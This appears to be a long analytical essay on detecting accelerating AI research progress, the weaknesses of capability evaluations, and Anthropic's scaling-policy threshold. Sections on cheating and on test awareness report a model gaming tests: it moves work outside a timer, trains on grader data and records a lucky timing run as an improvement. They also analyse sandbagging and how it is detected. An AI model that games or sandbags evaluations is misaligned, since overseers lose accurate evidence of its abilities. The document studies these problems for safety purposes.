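Suppose Anthropic's old trend of 13.6 index points a year suddenly doubles. After three months, the models are 3.4 points above the old line. Anthropic's intervals for recent models extend about four points or more on either side of the score, so 3.4 points could easily be noise. The difference between two such scores is even less certain. If their errors are independent, it could be off by about 5.7 points (4 × √2). The models take about five months to get that far above the old line, and they gain 11.3 points in total in that time. The errors are probably not fully independent, because the models are scored on many of the same benchmarks, so the real delay could be somewhat shorter.

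Actual delays have been longer. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR noted in its original 2025 report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the estimate depended on only six data points. METR confirmed the speedup with updated tasks in January 2026. Epoch AI dates the speedup to April or October 2024, depending on the measure, so confirmation took 15 to 21 months. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled since October 2025 also came more than a year after the change began. Two months earlier, Anthropic had described its jump as a one-time event.

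A company can cross a threshold during such a delay. On November 5, 2026, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In those 16 weeks, a developer moving at twice the old pace could gain another 8 points. METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low, so this delay probably did little harm.

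### False alarms and late alarms

A developer can detect a speedup sooner by reacting to smaller departures from the trend, but it will have more false alarms. Suppose a developer finishes a frontier model every three months, knows the old trend exactly, and measures each model to within four points 95% of the time. It raises an alarm whenever a model scores more than a chosen number of points above the old trend.

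| Distance that sets off the alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year with no speedup | Chance of catching a doubling after 3 months | Chance of catching it within 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 50% | 76% | Over 99% |
| 4 points | 9% | 38% | 95% |
| 6 points | 0.5% | 10% | 69% |

With the strictest rule, the developer almost never has a false alarm, but it has a 31% chance of missing the doubling for at least six months. In that time, its models make a year's worth of progress at the old pace. None of these rules can distinguish a faster pace from a single jump. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old line, which would have set off the first two alarms.

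Ho and colleagues detected simulated speedups in only two or three months, but their simulations had far more data, with between 40 and 120 models a year, whereas one company advances its own frontier only a few times a year. Noise in the scores affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the speedup made surprisingly little difference.

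The result also depends heavily on the cutoff. The method counts a speedup as detected if the new slope is at least twice the old one. In real data, the slope after the 2024 speedup was 1.95 times the old one, so it narrowly failed the test.

The best remedy is to respond differently to different alarms. A small departure from the trend can justify a few weeks of extra testing, which does little harm if the alarm is false, while stopping training needs stronger evidence. Developers can also gather more data by scoring checkpoints and unreleased models. METR did this at Anthropic, and the additional scores made a single jump a less convincing explanation, though they didn't rule it out. In May, METR (2026) also recommended indicators that would change before the index does. The evidence that these work is weaker, since Anthropic says its own internal indicators lag.

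### Tests that are too easy

A test gives the most information about a model that gets about half of it right. Under the logistic formula that Epoch and Anthropic use, the standard error of a capability estimate from one benchmark is roughly

1 / (α × √(N × p × (1 − p))),

where α is the benchmark's steepness, N is the number of questions, and p is the share the model answers correctly. For an invented benchmark with 200 questions and a steepness of 0.1, the error is 1.4 index points at a score of 50%, 2.4 points at 90%, and 7.1 points at 99%. The last of these equals about six months of progress at Anthropic's old pace.

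Adding benchmarks reduces the error only if they are hard enough. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, and Anthropic described the supply of hard ones as a bottleneck.

The tests for dangerous skills had also become too easy. On Anthropic's automated research tasks, Mythos Preview passed every threshold equivalent to four or eight hours of skilled human work. It also passed two of the three thresholds equivalent to 40 hours, so the tasks no longer helped rule out a large speedup of AI research. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the model solved all 35 that Anthropic ran in all ten attempts at each, so a much better hacker would get the same score.

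METR's time horizon estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The two ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months of progress at the pace METR has recently measured. Two models released a year apart could have overlapping intervals even if the second was far more capable.

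Harder tests are the obvious remedy. The open-ended tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November suggest they can work, since models still have room to improve on them, but such tasks take people longer to write and grade. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that evaluators publish diagnostic plots along with the horizons, particularly when they add longer tasks. Readers could then see whether human working time still predicts how hard a task is for the models, and so whether a horizon is still meaningful.

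### Tests that miss a model's best performance

Elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance, can only establish a lower limit on what the model can do, because someone else may find a better prompt or better software. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 experimental software for the task of speeding up a small program, the model's result rose from just below the mark equivalent to eight hours of human work to well past the 40-hour mark.

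Simple mistakes can have a similar effect. Anthropic found that a bug had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), even if they could handle a million. It retested Opus 4.6 and updated the scores. Its earlier conclusions did not change, but the company could easily have missed the bug.

Too little testing time can also make a model look less capable than it is. An outside group asked Mythos Preview to rediscover five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning problem. It found four, and Opus 4.6 found two. The evaluators thought an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to reach the four insights. But they had time for only a limited number of experiments by the model, and they treated the result as a minimum. Some of Anthropic's staff also expected Mythos Preview to do better with more work on the software around it. In a company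 survey of 18 people, only one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, but four more gave it a 50% chance of reaching that level after three months of such work.

Safety training can hide abilities too, because a refusal counts as a failure. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should test a model both before and after adding protections. The first test measures what the model could do for someone who stole it or got around the protections, and the second measures how well the protections work. If a company reports only the second, readers can't tell a weak model from a strong one that refuses.

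If every model's score were too low by the same amount, the trend would still be accurate. The trend becomes inaccurate when elicitation improves from one model to the next. If a company builds better testing software and uses it only on its newest model, its progress will seem to have sped up. To avoid this, evaluators can rerun the older models with the new software. The choice of software can make a large difference. In the small-program task, Opus 4.6 with the experimental software did slightly better than Mythos Preview with the standard software.

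### Cheating and leaked answers

Models sometimes get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test. Anthropic caught Mythos Preview doing this in two ways it hadn't seen before in these tests. In a task to make training code run faster, a timer measured one part of the program. The model moved the work outside that part, so the timed step only looked up a finished answer. In a forecasting task, the model found the data the grader would use and trained on it.

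Anthropic's software checked every record for cheating and technical faults. The company then left out the affected attempts, and people reviewed every attempt that got the maximum score. This process caught both tricks, which is good evidence that it is worth doing, but it can't show how many others it missed. A more capable model will probably find flaws that are harder to spot. Evaluators could prevent these two tricks by timing the whole program and keeping the grading data out of the model's reach, but they often learn about a flaw only after a model has used it.

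A model can also raise its score through luck. During ordinary internal work, Mythos Preview finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code. The program typically took 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded one lucky run of 7.473 as a new best, a 1.4% improvement unrelated to the code. Scoring the median of many runs instead of the best removes this kind of gain.

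Contamination occurs when a model's training data contain a test's questions or answers, so the model can succeed by remembering them. Its effect on scores is hard to separate from that of legitimate practice on similar problems. Ho and colleagues tested for the combined effect of the two by comparing nine recent benchmarks that AI companies had used in their own announcements with ten that they hadn't. Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress at the pace of the time. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences of a similar size, so the result doesn't show that companies were inflating their scores. It also doesn't rule out a modest effect, and it covers only models released up to 2025.

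Unpublished tests are the best protection against memorized answers. Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies, gave Anthropic's models an unpublished RNA sequence design task that it had also given to 57 leading specialists since 2018. On average, Mythos Preview did better than three quarters of the specialists at both predicting how sequences would behave and designing new ones. It also did moderately better than Opus 4.6. The model could not have memorized the answers, so at least some of its improvement was real. However, outsiders can't check private tests.

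### Which benchmarks and which models

Two evaluators who apply the same method to honest scores can still disagree about the pace because they include different benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues recalculated their index 100 times with random selections of benchmarks, the yearly improvement was between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of cases, or within about 20% of their main estimate. That range is fairly small for estimating a trend, but an error of that size could move a speedup of 1.7 times above a cutoff of 2.

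Random selections also understate the problem, because real collections of benchmarks differ systematically. Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, while outsiders estimated that it was on trend on Epoch's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's collection has more coding and more tasks that models do on their own, while mathematics accounts for more of the recent progress on Epoch's. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because coding and working independently are more useful for automating AI research.

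The estimated pace also depends on which models are included and how the trend lines are drawn. After METR's assessment, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had an AI model redraw the assessment's main graph with different trend lines and subsets of models. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits the scores quite well. METR's own lines have no jump and a pace 1.9 times the old one. Both versions show a speedup, but a developer using the first to plan safeguards would expect a slower rise.

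The gap between benchmarks and real work is larger. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from models' ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal research. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 21 months at METR's recent pace. If that factor stayed constant, forecasters would have the rate of progress right but expect each level of ability 21 months too early. But Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, which would mean that progress on real work is also slower than the benchmarks suggest.

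Some of that gap may come from the estimates, because METR did not measure those horizons directly. The estimates apply a formula to models much stronger than the ones it was based on. Even so, a 33-fold gap is too large to ignore, and data from real work avoid many of the problems of a fixed test.

To deal with these choices, evaluators can fix their benchmarks and models in advance, publish results for reasonable alternatives, and check whether a separately built index agrees. For example, nostalgebraist points out that the rise in Anthropic's pace in late 2025 also appears on Epoch's public index. The rise therefore can't be just a product of Anthropic's private benchmarks, although the two indexes still disagree about Mythos Preview.

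### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of cases in the UK AI Security Institute's alignment evaluation, and OpenAI has seen a similar trend. According to a summary in AIAIAI.FYI's news feed *AI safety*, newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

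In an alignment test, suspicion alone weakens the evidence, because a model with harmful goals would also have a reason to behave well.

Capability tests are different, because a model can't pretend to solve a problem that is beyond it. A coding benchmark looks like a test anyway, and training mostly rewards models for doing well on such problems. Suspecting a test lowers a model's score only if the model also has a reason to fail and can do so unnoticed. It could even raise the score if the model works out what the grader rewards and aims for that. The 96% figure therefore means that evaluators can't count on a model being unaware of the test if it ever does have a reason to fail, not that 96% of capability scores are too low.

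Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, could have a large effect. Suppose a model is 15 points above the difficulty of a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, so its true score should be 82%. If it deliberately fails a fifth of the questions it could answer, it scores 65%, which would put it only about 6 points above the difficulty. The missing 9 points equal more than seven months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. If models began to do this on every benchmark just as progress sped up, the index could stay on its old trend line.

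Sandbagging on everything would be hard to hide, because the model would also have to do badly in daily work. In April, Anthropic saw the opposite with Mythos Preview, which passed nearly all the company's formal research tasks but made mistakes in ordinary use that a good researcher wouldn't. In one long session, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written. This is good evidence against general sandbagging, but it doesn't rule out sandbagging only on dangerous skills, such as weapons design, which staff rarely ask for in daily work.

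For those skills, evaluators can predict a model's score from its general ability and investigate when the actual score is much lower. The prediction is only moderately accurate. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, Ho and colleagues' index explained an average of 71% of the variation, and some of the rest came from real differences in skill, such as Claude models being weaker with images. The check could therefore catch a model that deliberately scores far below its ability, but not one that scores slightly below it.

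Evaluators can also train a copy of the model on similar tasks and reward it for success. This is a strong remedy if the model sometimes succeeds, because training reinforces what worked, but it doesn't work if the model never makes a real attempt, because there is no success to reward.

A third approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic looked inside Mythos Preview for signs of unstated awareness that it was being tested, and also suppressed the internal representations of that awareness. If suppressing them raised a model's score on a dangerous skill, that would be strong evidence of sandbagging. An unchanged score would be weaker evidence against it, because suppressing part of a network can also damage the model's abilities and cancel out a gain.

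### The gap between internal and public models

Outsiders can correct for every problem above and still misjudge the current level of capability, because a company's best model may not be public. METR's assessment of Anthropic plotted internal models by the date when most employees could use them, which allows a rough estimate of the gap. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compared the best internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model averaged about 5 points higher on Anthropic's index. Other assumptions gave 4.5 and 5.4 points.

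At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, 5 points are about 4.4 months of progress, but at the recent rate of 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's graph, they are about two months. Two months is the better estimate of how far behind outsiders were, since it is based on how fast Anthropic's models were actually improving. Someone relying on public models alone might therefore need about seven months to notice a doubling, compared with five for someone inside.

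The gap varies widely around the average. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on February 24, but its scores weren't public until April 7, six weeks later. The first public model at that level was Claude Fable 5, whose system card came out nine weeks after that, on June 9. At other times the gap was small. dprkay notes that two internal versions in METR's graph have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, about three weeks of progress.

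If the gap between internal and public models is constant, the public trend is only late. If the gap is growing, the public trend is also too flat, because internal models are improving faster than the ones outsiders can test. Attempts to make releases safer can widen the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists three cases from 2026: Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos, US export controls on Fable, and the government's restriction of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It tentatively recommends delaying a release only if the company also slows its internal progress. Brinton goes further and would let companies use only their publicly released models for AI research.

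That rule is simple to state and would remove most of the gap, but it could lead a company to release a dangerous model early so that its own researchers could use it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) instead calls for earlier tests of dangerous abilities, better forecasts before training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. In 2026, METR's work at Anthropic showed that outsiders with access can score a company's internal models. If companies published such scores within a few weeks of giving a model to their staff, the public would know how capable the model was without being able to misuse it.

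## What must a developer do when a threshold is reached?

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up AI research. Its policy requires it to carry out a set of security and monitoring projects and publish more about the risks. It must delay development only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all of them clearly have stronger protections than it does. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to hold back any model whose required safeguards weren't ready, whatever its competitors did.

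### How three companies define the threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, or a pace of progress, at which a developer's policy calls for specified safety measures. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each describe two ways of reaching one in AI research. AI could become able to replace the researchers, or progress could become much faster. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

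| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster progress | Twice the pace expected without AI's help, and twice the fastest extended pace seen without it | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI has sped up progress substantially compared with historical rates |
| Automation | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | A superhuman AI research scientist | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
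| Evidence | Observed or expected progress, and a plausible case that automation caused much of it | Automated tests, followed by expert investigations | Early-warning tests with alert levels |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | A corporate governance body |
| What follows | Security projects, monitoring and published risk analysis | A halt to further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and an approved safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

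OpenAI has the strictest consequence but also the highest threshold. If "several months" means three, a company moving at five times its 2024 pace would make 15 months of progress, by 2024 standards, before this rule applied. A company that moved at four times its 2024 pace for years would never trigger it, unless it also built the superhuman researcher. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, for AI that helps as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which requires stronger security but no halt. It can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor.

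In February 2025, Google DeepMind gave twice the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example of substantial acceleration, and in September it removed the example. This avoids false precision, but outsiders can no longer tell when the company has reached the threshold.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development can continue. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board and has no financial stake in the company, of their decision. The board and the Trust must approve the decision in advance only if it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

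### From a promise to pause to a promise to publish

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could seriously help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. If Anthropic became able to train stronger models before it could protect them, it would pause training until the safeguards were ready. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined and planned to define them once it knew more about the models that would need them.

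The policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and it turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

Rules for automated AI research were harder to write. Anthropic added a threshold for it in October 2024, then split it in March 2025 into a lower level for automating entry-level research and a higher one for dramatic acceleration. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but admitted that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like." Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy.

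The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't commit to following alone. It also replaces the old promise to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level, whatever others did, with regular Risk Reports and public goals that Anthropic calls nonbinding.

### Anthropic's reasons, and the objections

Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that persuaded other companies and governments to act. Instead, as it explained when it released the new version, models entered a "zone of ambiguity." They passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended.

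Government action had also been slow, and the higher safety levels might have been impossible for one company to reach. RAND, a research institute, ranks the security of AI models from 1 to 5. Level 5 is supposed to withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable state hackers, which RAND considers currently impossible. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

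The main argument against a careful company stopping while others continue is that the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to study the strongest models. This argument has some force when competitors are close. If the leader is two months ahead and stops for six months, the others pass it after two, so the pause delays the frontier by two months at most.

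Every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody stops. Anthropic tries to address this with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has developed or is about to develop a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no one else soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case and its own protections are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. This uncertainty tends to leave it free to continue.

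The ambiguity argument is a less convincing reason for dropping the promise. Under the old policy, a company that couldn't show it was safely below a threshold had to act as if it had crossed it. Anthropic put its biological safeguards into use under this rule, so ambiguous evidence made it more careful. Such evidence failed to persuade governments, but Anthropic could have kept its own rule while looking for better ways to persuade them.

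Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, discusses the document Anthropic filed as a step toward selling shares to the public. He reads it as confirming that the company will not slow down on its own, and as downplaying both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thinks it shows that recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, the threshold marks a commercial goal as well as a danger, and the people who decide whether the company has reached it have reasons to want to reach it.

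The old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded, because nobody had specified the safeguards that the most dangerous models would need. Without them, no one could have said when a pause should end. The new policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if other companies' models are just as risky. In April the company added a reminder that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should.

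### What counts as a doubling

Anthropic has revised the threshold twice since February. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set it at a model that could compress two years of AI progress from 2018–2024 into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the models' progress. On April 2, in version 3.1, Anthropic said it meant progress in aggregate capabilities.

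A threshold based on productivity is much easier to reach than one based on capabilities. By the simple rules used earlier, doubling every researcher's productivity speeds up overall progress by only about a fifth. Cotra thinks that doubling progress requires a tenfold productivity gain, which she compares to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. The median answer in Anthropic's March survey was a fourfold gain. Taken at face value, that would have been well past a threshold based on productivity but far short of one based on capabilities. Anthropic described the change as minor on its website, but as partly substantive in the policy's changelog.

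The baseline also needed fixing. The pace of progress on Epoch's public index had already roughly doubled in April 2024, without AI doing much of the research. The industry could therefore have appeared to meet the February definition just by continuing at that pace.

In July, version 3.4 therefore introduced two comparisons. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The table applies the two comparisons to invented cases in which the fastest extended pace before AI began to help was 14 index points a year.

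| Case | Pace now | Pace without AI | Twice both baselines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles a steady pace | 28 | 14 | Yes |
| AI and extra computing power each speed things up | 28 | 20 | No, only 1.4 times the pace without AI |
| AI makes up for ideas getting harder to find | 14 | 5 | No, no faster than before |
| AI doubles researchers' productivity | 17 | 14 | No, 1.2 times both |

The third case was Anthropic's main reason for the July revision. In that case, AI almost triples the pace of progress, which would nearly stop without it. But Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace might never accelerate. The drawback is that a company could come to depend almost wholly on AI for its research, with consequences for human oversight, and still remain below the threshold.

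### Has Anthropic crossed it?

In its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered models up to July 15, Anthropic said its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that something other than AI caused the 2025 speedup, but thought its models were a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. The company still rated the risk from automated research as "low," but with noticeably less confidence than before, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

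METR agreed about the risk but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. METR calls it an early-warning threshold because a company could cross it well before AI research became catastrophically dangerous. However, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the company had not crossed it by July.

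Much of the argument was about the difference between an acceleration factor of 1.97, which METR derived from one of Anthropic's indicators, and a factor of 2. Anthropic's old pace was 13.6 index points a year, so a factor of 1.97 gives 26.8 points a year and a factor of 2 gives 27.2. Anthropic's intervals for a single model's score extend about four points either way, ten times that 0.4-point difference. No existing measurement could show whether the company's acceleration was above or below 2.

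The day after METR published, Cotra went further and argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She based this on METR's broader assessment, which put the past year's acceleration at 1.9 and attributed most of it to AI. Her evidence covered the period up to October, so she could be right even if the July models had fallen short.

Whether she is right depends partly on what the policy means by "the rate we'd expect" without AI. If it means the old trend carried forward, 1.9 is close enough to 2, given the uncertainty. If it means how fast Anthropic would progress today without AI's help, METR's central figures imply that AI makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast, which falls short of doubling. The evidence could still meet the other condition, that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. That condition is much easier to satisfy, and an 80% share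 would be more than enough. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to apply in practice.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising its S-1. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, in a second amendment to the S-1, the company wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold."

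The last two statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. The company based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Zinner points out that it makes sense to count expectations because the research behind a faster trend is already over by the time the trend shows up in benchmark scores, so a company that waited for proof would always decide too late.

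But outsiders can't check an expectation the way METR could check the July figures. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Zinner also found no announcement of the determination outside the filing. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full evidence and supports a proposal to subpoena it.

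Anthropic has now in effect conceded METR and Cotra's point. It could have kept arguing about the 1.97 figure, but it declared the threshold met based on a forecast, earlier than a strict reading of past data would have required. How much that matters depends on what the company has to do next.

### What Anthropic has to do now

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to finish ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers. It also plans to log all critical AI development, a state it calls "eyes on everything", and to use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the principles the company has published for its models. It will test those models' behavior systematically, partly by examining their internal workings. It aims to become better at finding ways around its own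 safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such flaws.

These goals would help close the oversight gap, but the company hasn't met them yet. It aims to finish broadly hardening its security by July 1, 2027, almost eight months after it declared the threshold met. The work could be done in time if the acceleration the company expects is still some way off, but the safeguards would be about a year late if METR's doubts about the July models were justified.

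The standards Anthropic recommends for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should have a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most powerful states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, which probably means security at about RAND's level 4. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. The developer should also show that its models have not acquired dangerous goals, and should allow for the possibility that AI systems manipulated the evidence, since by then they may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment. Anthropic's next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027 under its schedule of one every three to six months, should explain how far the company is from meeting these standards.

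An outside review is required if that report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold and the public version omits information a reader would need. Reviewers would then see almost everything and could publish anything except confidential information. The Trust would have to approve the reviewers. Those terms are better than the ones METR had for its October review of the misalignment section, which Anthropic could have vetoed. Jurkovic and colleagues already expected future terms to differ.

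However, the rule applies to models, and Anthropic has said that its overall progress met the threshold but its newest model did not. Taken literally, the rule might not require external review of a report that covers only current models. But Anthropic's plans for this threshold include external review, so the company probably would not use this loophole.

A critical review doesn't oblige Anthropic to do anything either. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February edition, found the company's argument inadequate but agreed with its conclusion. Anthropic kept its models in use. The policy lets reviewers comment, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision.

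Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay seems likely to apply. For the first, Anthropic could argue that it will "imminently develop" a model past the threshold, but it would also need clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. OpenAI's best model is alongside Anthropic's at the top of the public index. The second requires strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model has contained the risk, which is hard to imagine after OpenAI's incidents in 2026. So far, Anthropic has said that it is evaluating what meeting the threshold implies and will publish more.

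### A proposal to stop sooner

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, has proposed a stronger rule, under which a developer would pause once the pace of software progress had doubled, unless it already had protections in place. Software progress means gains from better algorithms and training methods, not from using more chips.

This would stop a company sooner than Anthropic's threshold. If methods and computation normally contribute equally to progress, doubling the rate at which methods improve makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Methods would have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Stopping sooner could be valuable because a company whose research is speeding itself up may move quickly from the first point to the second.

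By METR's central estimate, Anthropic would already have passed this limit. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and computation is growing no faster, methods are improving about 2.8 times as fast. At the low end of METR's range, overall progress is 1.3 times as fast and methods are improving 1.6 times as fast, so the rule would not yet apply. As with Anthropic's threshold, the decision to stop could depend on which end of a wide interval one believes. The problem is worse here because someone must also separate the gains from software from those from computation, and companies keep the necessary data secret.

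The advantage of Forethought's rule is that a company must stop unless it can show that it is ready, whereas under Anthropic's policy the company continues unless special circumstances require a delay. This gives a developer a strong reason to build the protections before it reaches the limit, as Anthropic's original policy did for biological weapons. The rule would still need an agreed list of protections and someone other than the developer to check them. Otherwise, a company could declare itself ready and continue.

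### Decisions that test results have changed

Companies have changed releases because of what they found in tests. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners who would use it to find and fix security flaws, because the model was so good at hacking. The Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this, since cyberattacks aren't among the four dangers for which it sets thresholds. The decision supports Anthropic's claim that it will act without a binding rule, but the company could also have released the model widely without breaking its policy.

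OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of how the model behaved. A month earlier, uncertainty about an Astra model's hacking ability was enough for the company to slow that model's release.

No developer has publicly held back a model or slowed its research because of a measured rate of progress. In every known case, the developer was responding to an ability, a pattern of behavior or an incident that had already happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's November determination comes closest because it is a formal finding about the pace of progress, but the company has not announced any delay as a result.

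One practical reason is that a dangerous ability belongs to a particular model, which a company can refuse to release or switch off, while a fast rate of progress belongs to the company's research as a whole. Withholding a product wouldn't slow that research, and could even speed it up by freeing chips for experiments. To respond directly, a developer would have to limit its own researchers, for example by giving them less computing power or keeping the newest models out of AI research. Those steps set the developer back more than a late release does, and the evidence for taking them is less certain.

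### What the law requires

Governments have begun to make some of these voluntary practices mandatory. The EU, California and New York all require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which Anthropic counts as a success of its original policy. None of them sets a pace of progress at which a company must stop.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
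|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Published July 2025; a voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Testing during development | Lighter tests at points the company chooses, such as set amounts of computation; a full assessment before release | No set schedule; companies must publish how they assess risk and follow it | Broadly the same as California |
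| Regular reports | A report on each model to the EU's AI Office | A public report with each new model, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Broadly the same as California, with a new state office for oversight |
| Serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Within 72 hours |

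The European code comes closest to requiring a pause. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, including the risk of loss of control. Each company writes its own criteria for "acceptable", though the AI Office can question those criteria. Signatories must also estimate when they will reach the next level of risk they have defined. Neither American law requires such a forecast.

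In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow its own published framework. This makes a company's promises enforceable but also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic meets its legal duties through separate documents, so violating its Responsible Scaling Policy would not automatically break the law.

California's requirement that developers summarize the risks from internal use of their models could be the most useful of these duties for monitoring the pace of research, since AI speeds up research inside a company before the public sees the models. Developers send the summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

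## How could measurements be used to slow AI development across companies?

Companies' current policies usually let them continue development for as long as their competitors do. A limit on all companies at once would remove that reason to continue, but each company would need to know that the others were obeying it. The measurements would therefore have to convince competitors who suspect each other of cheating, which is harder than informing a developer about its own models.

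A company that slows down alone can fall behind without slowing the field. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI's best model was roughly level with Anthropic's in November, so OpenAI could make the next advance on its old schedule and the field would hardly slow.

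Competitors would also struggle to confirm the delay from test scores. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 index points a year, or 3.3 points in six weeks, which is less than the margin of error on a single score.

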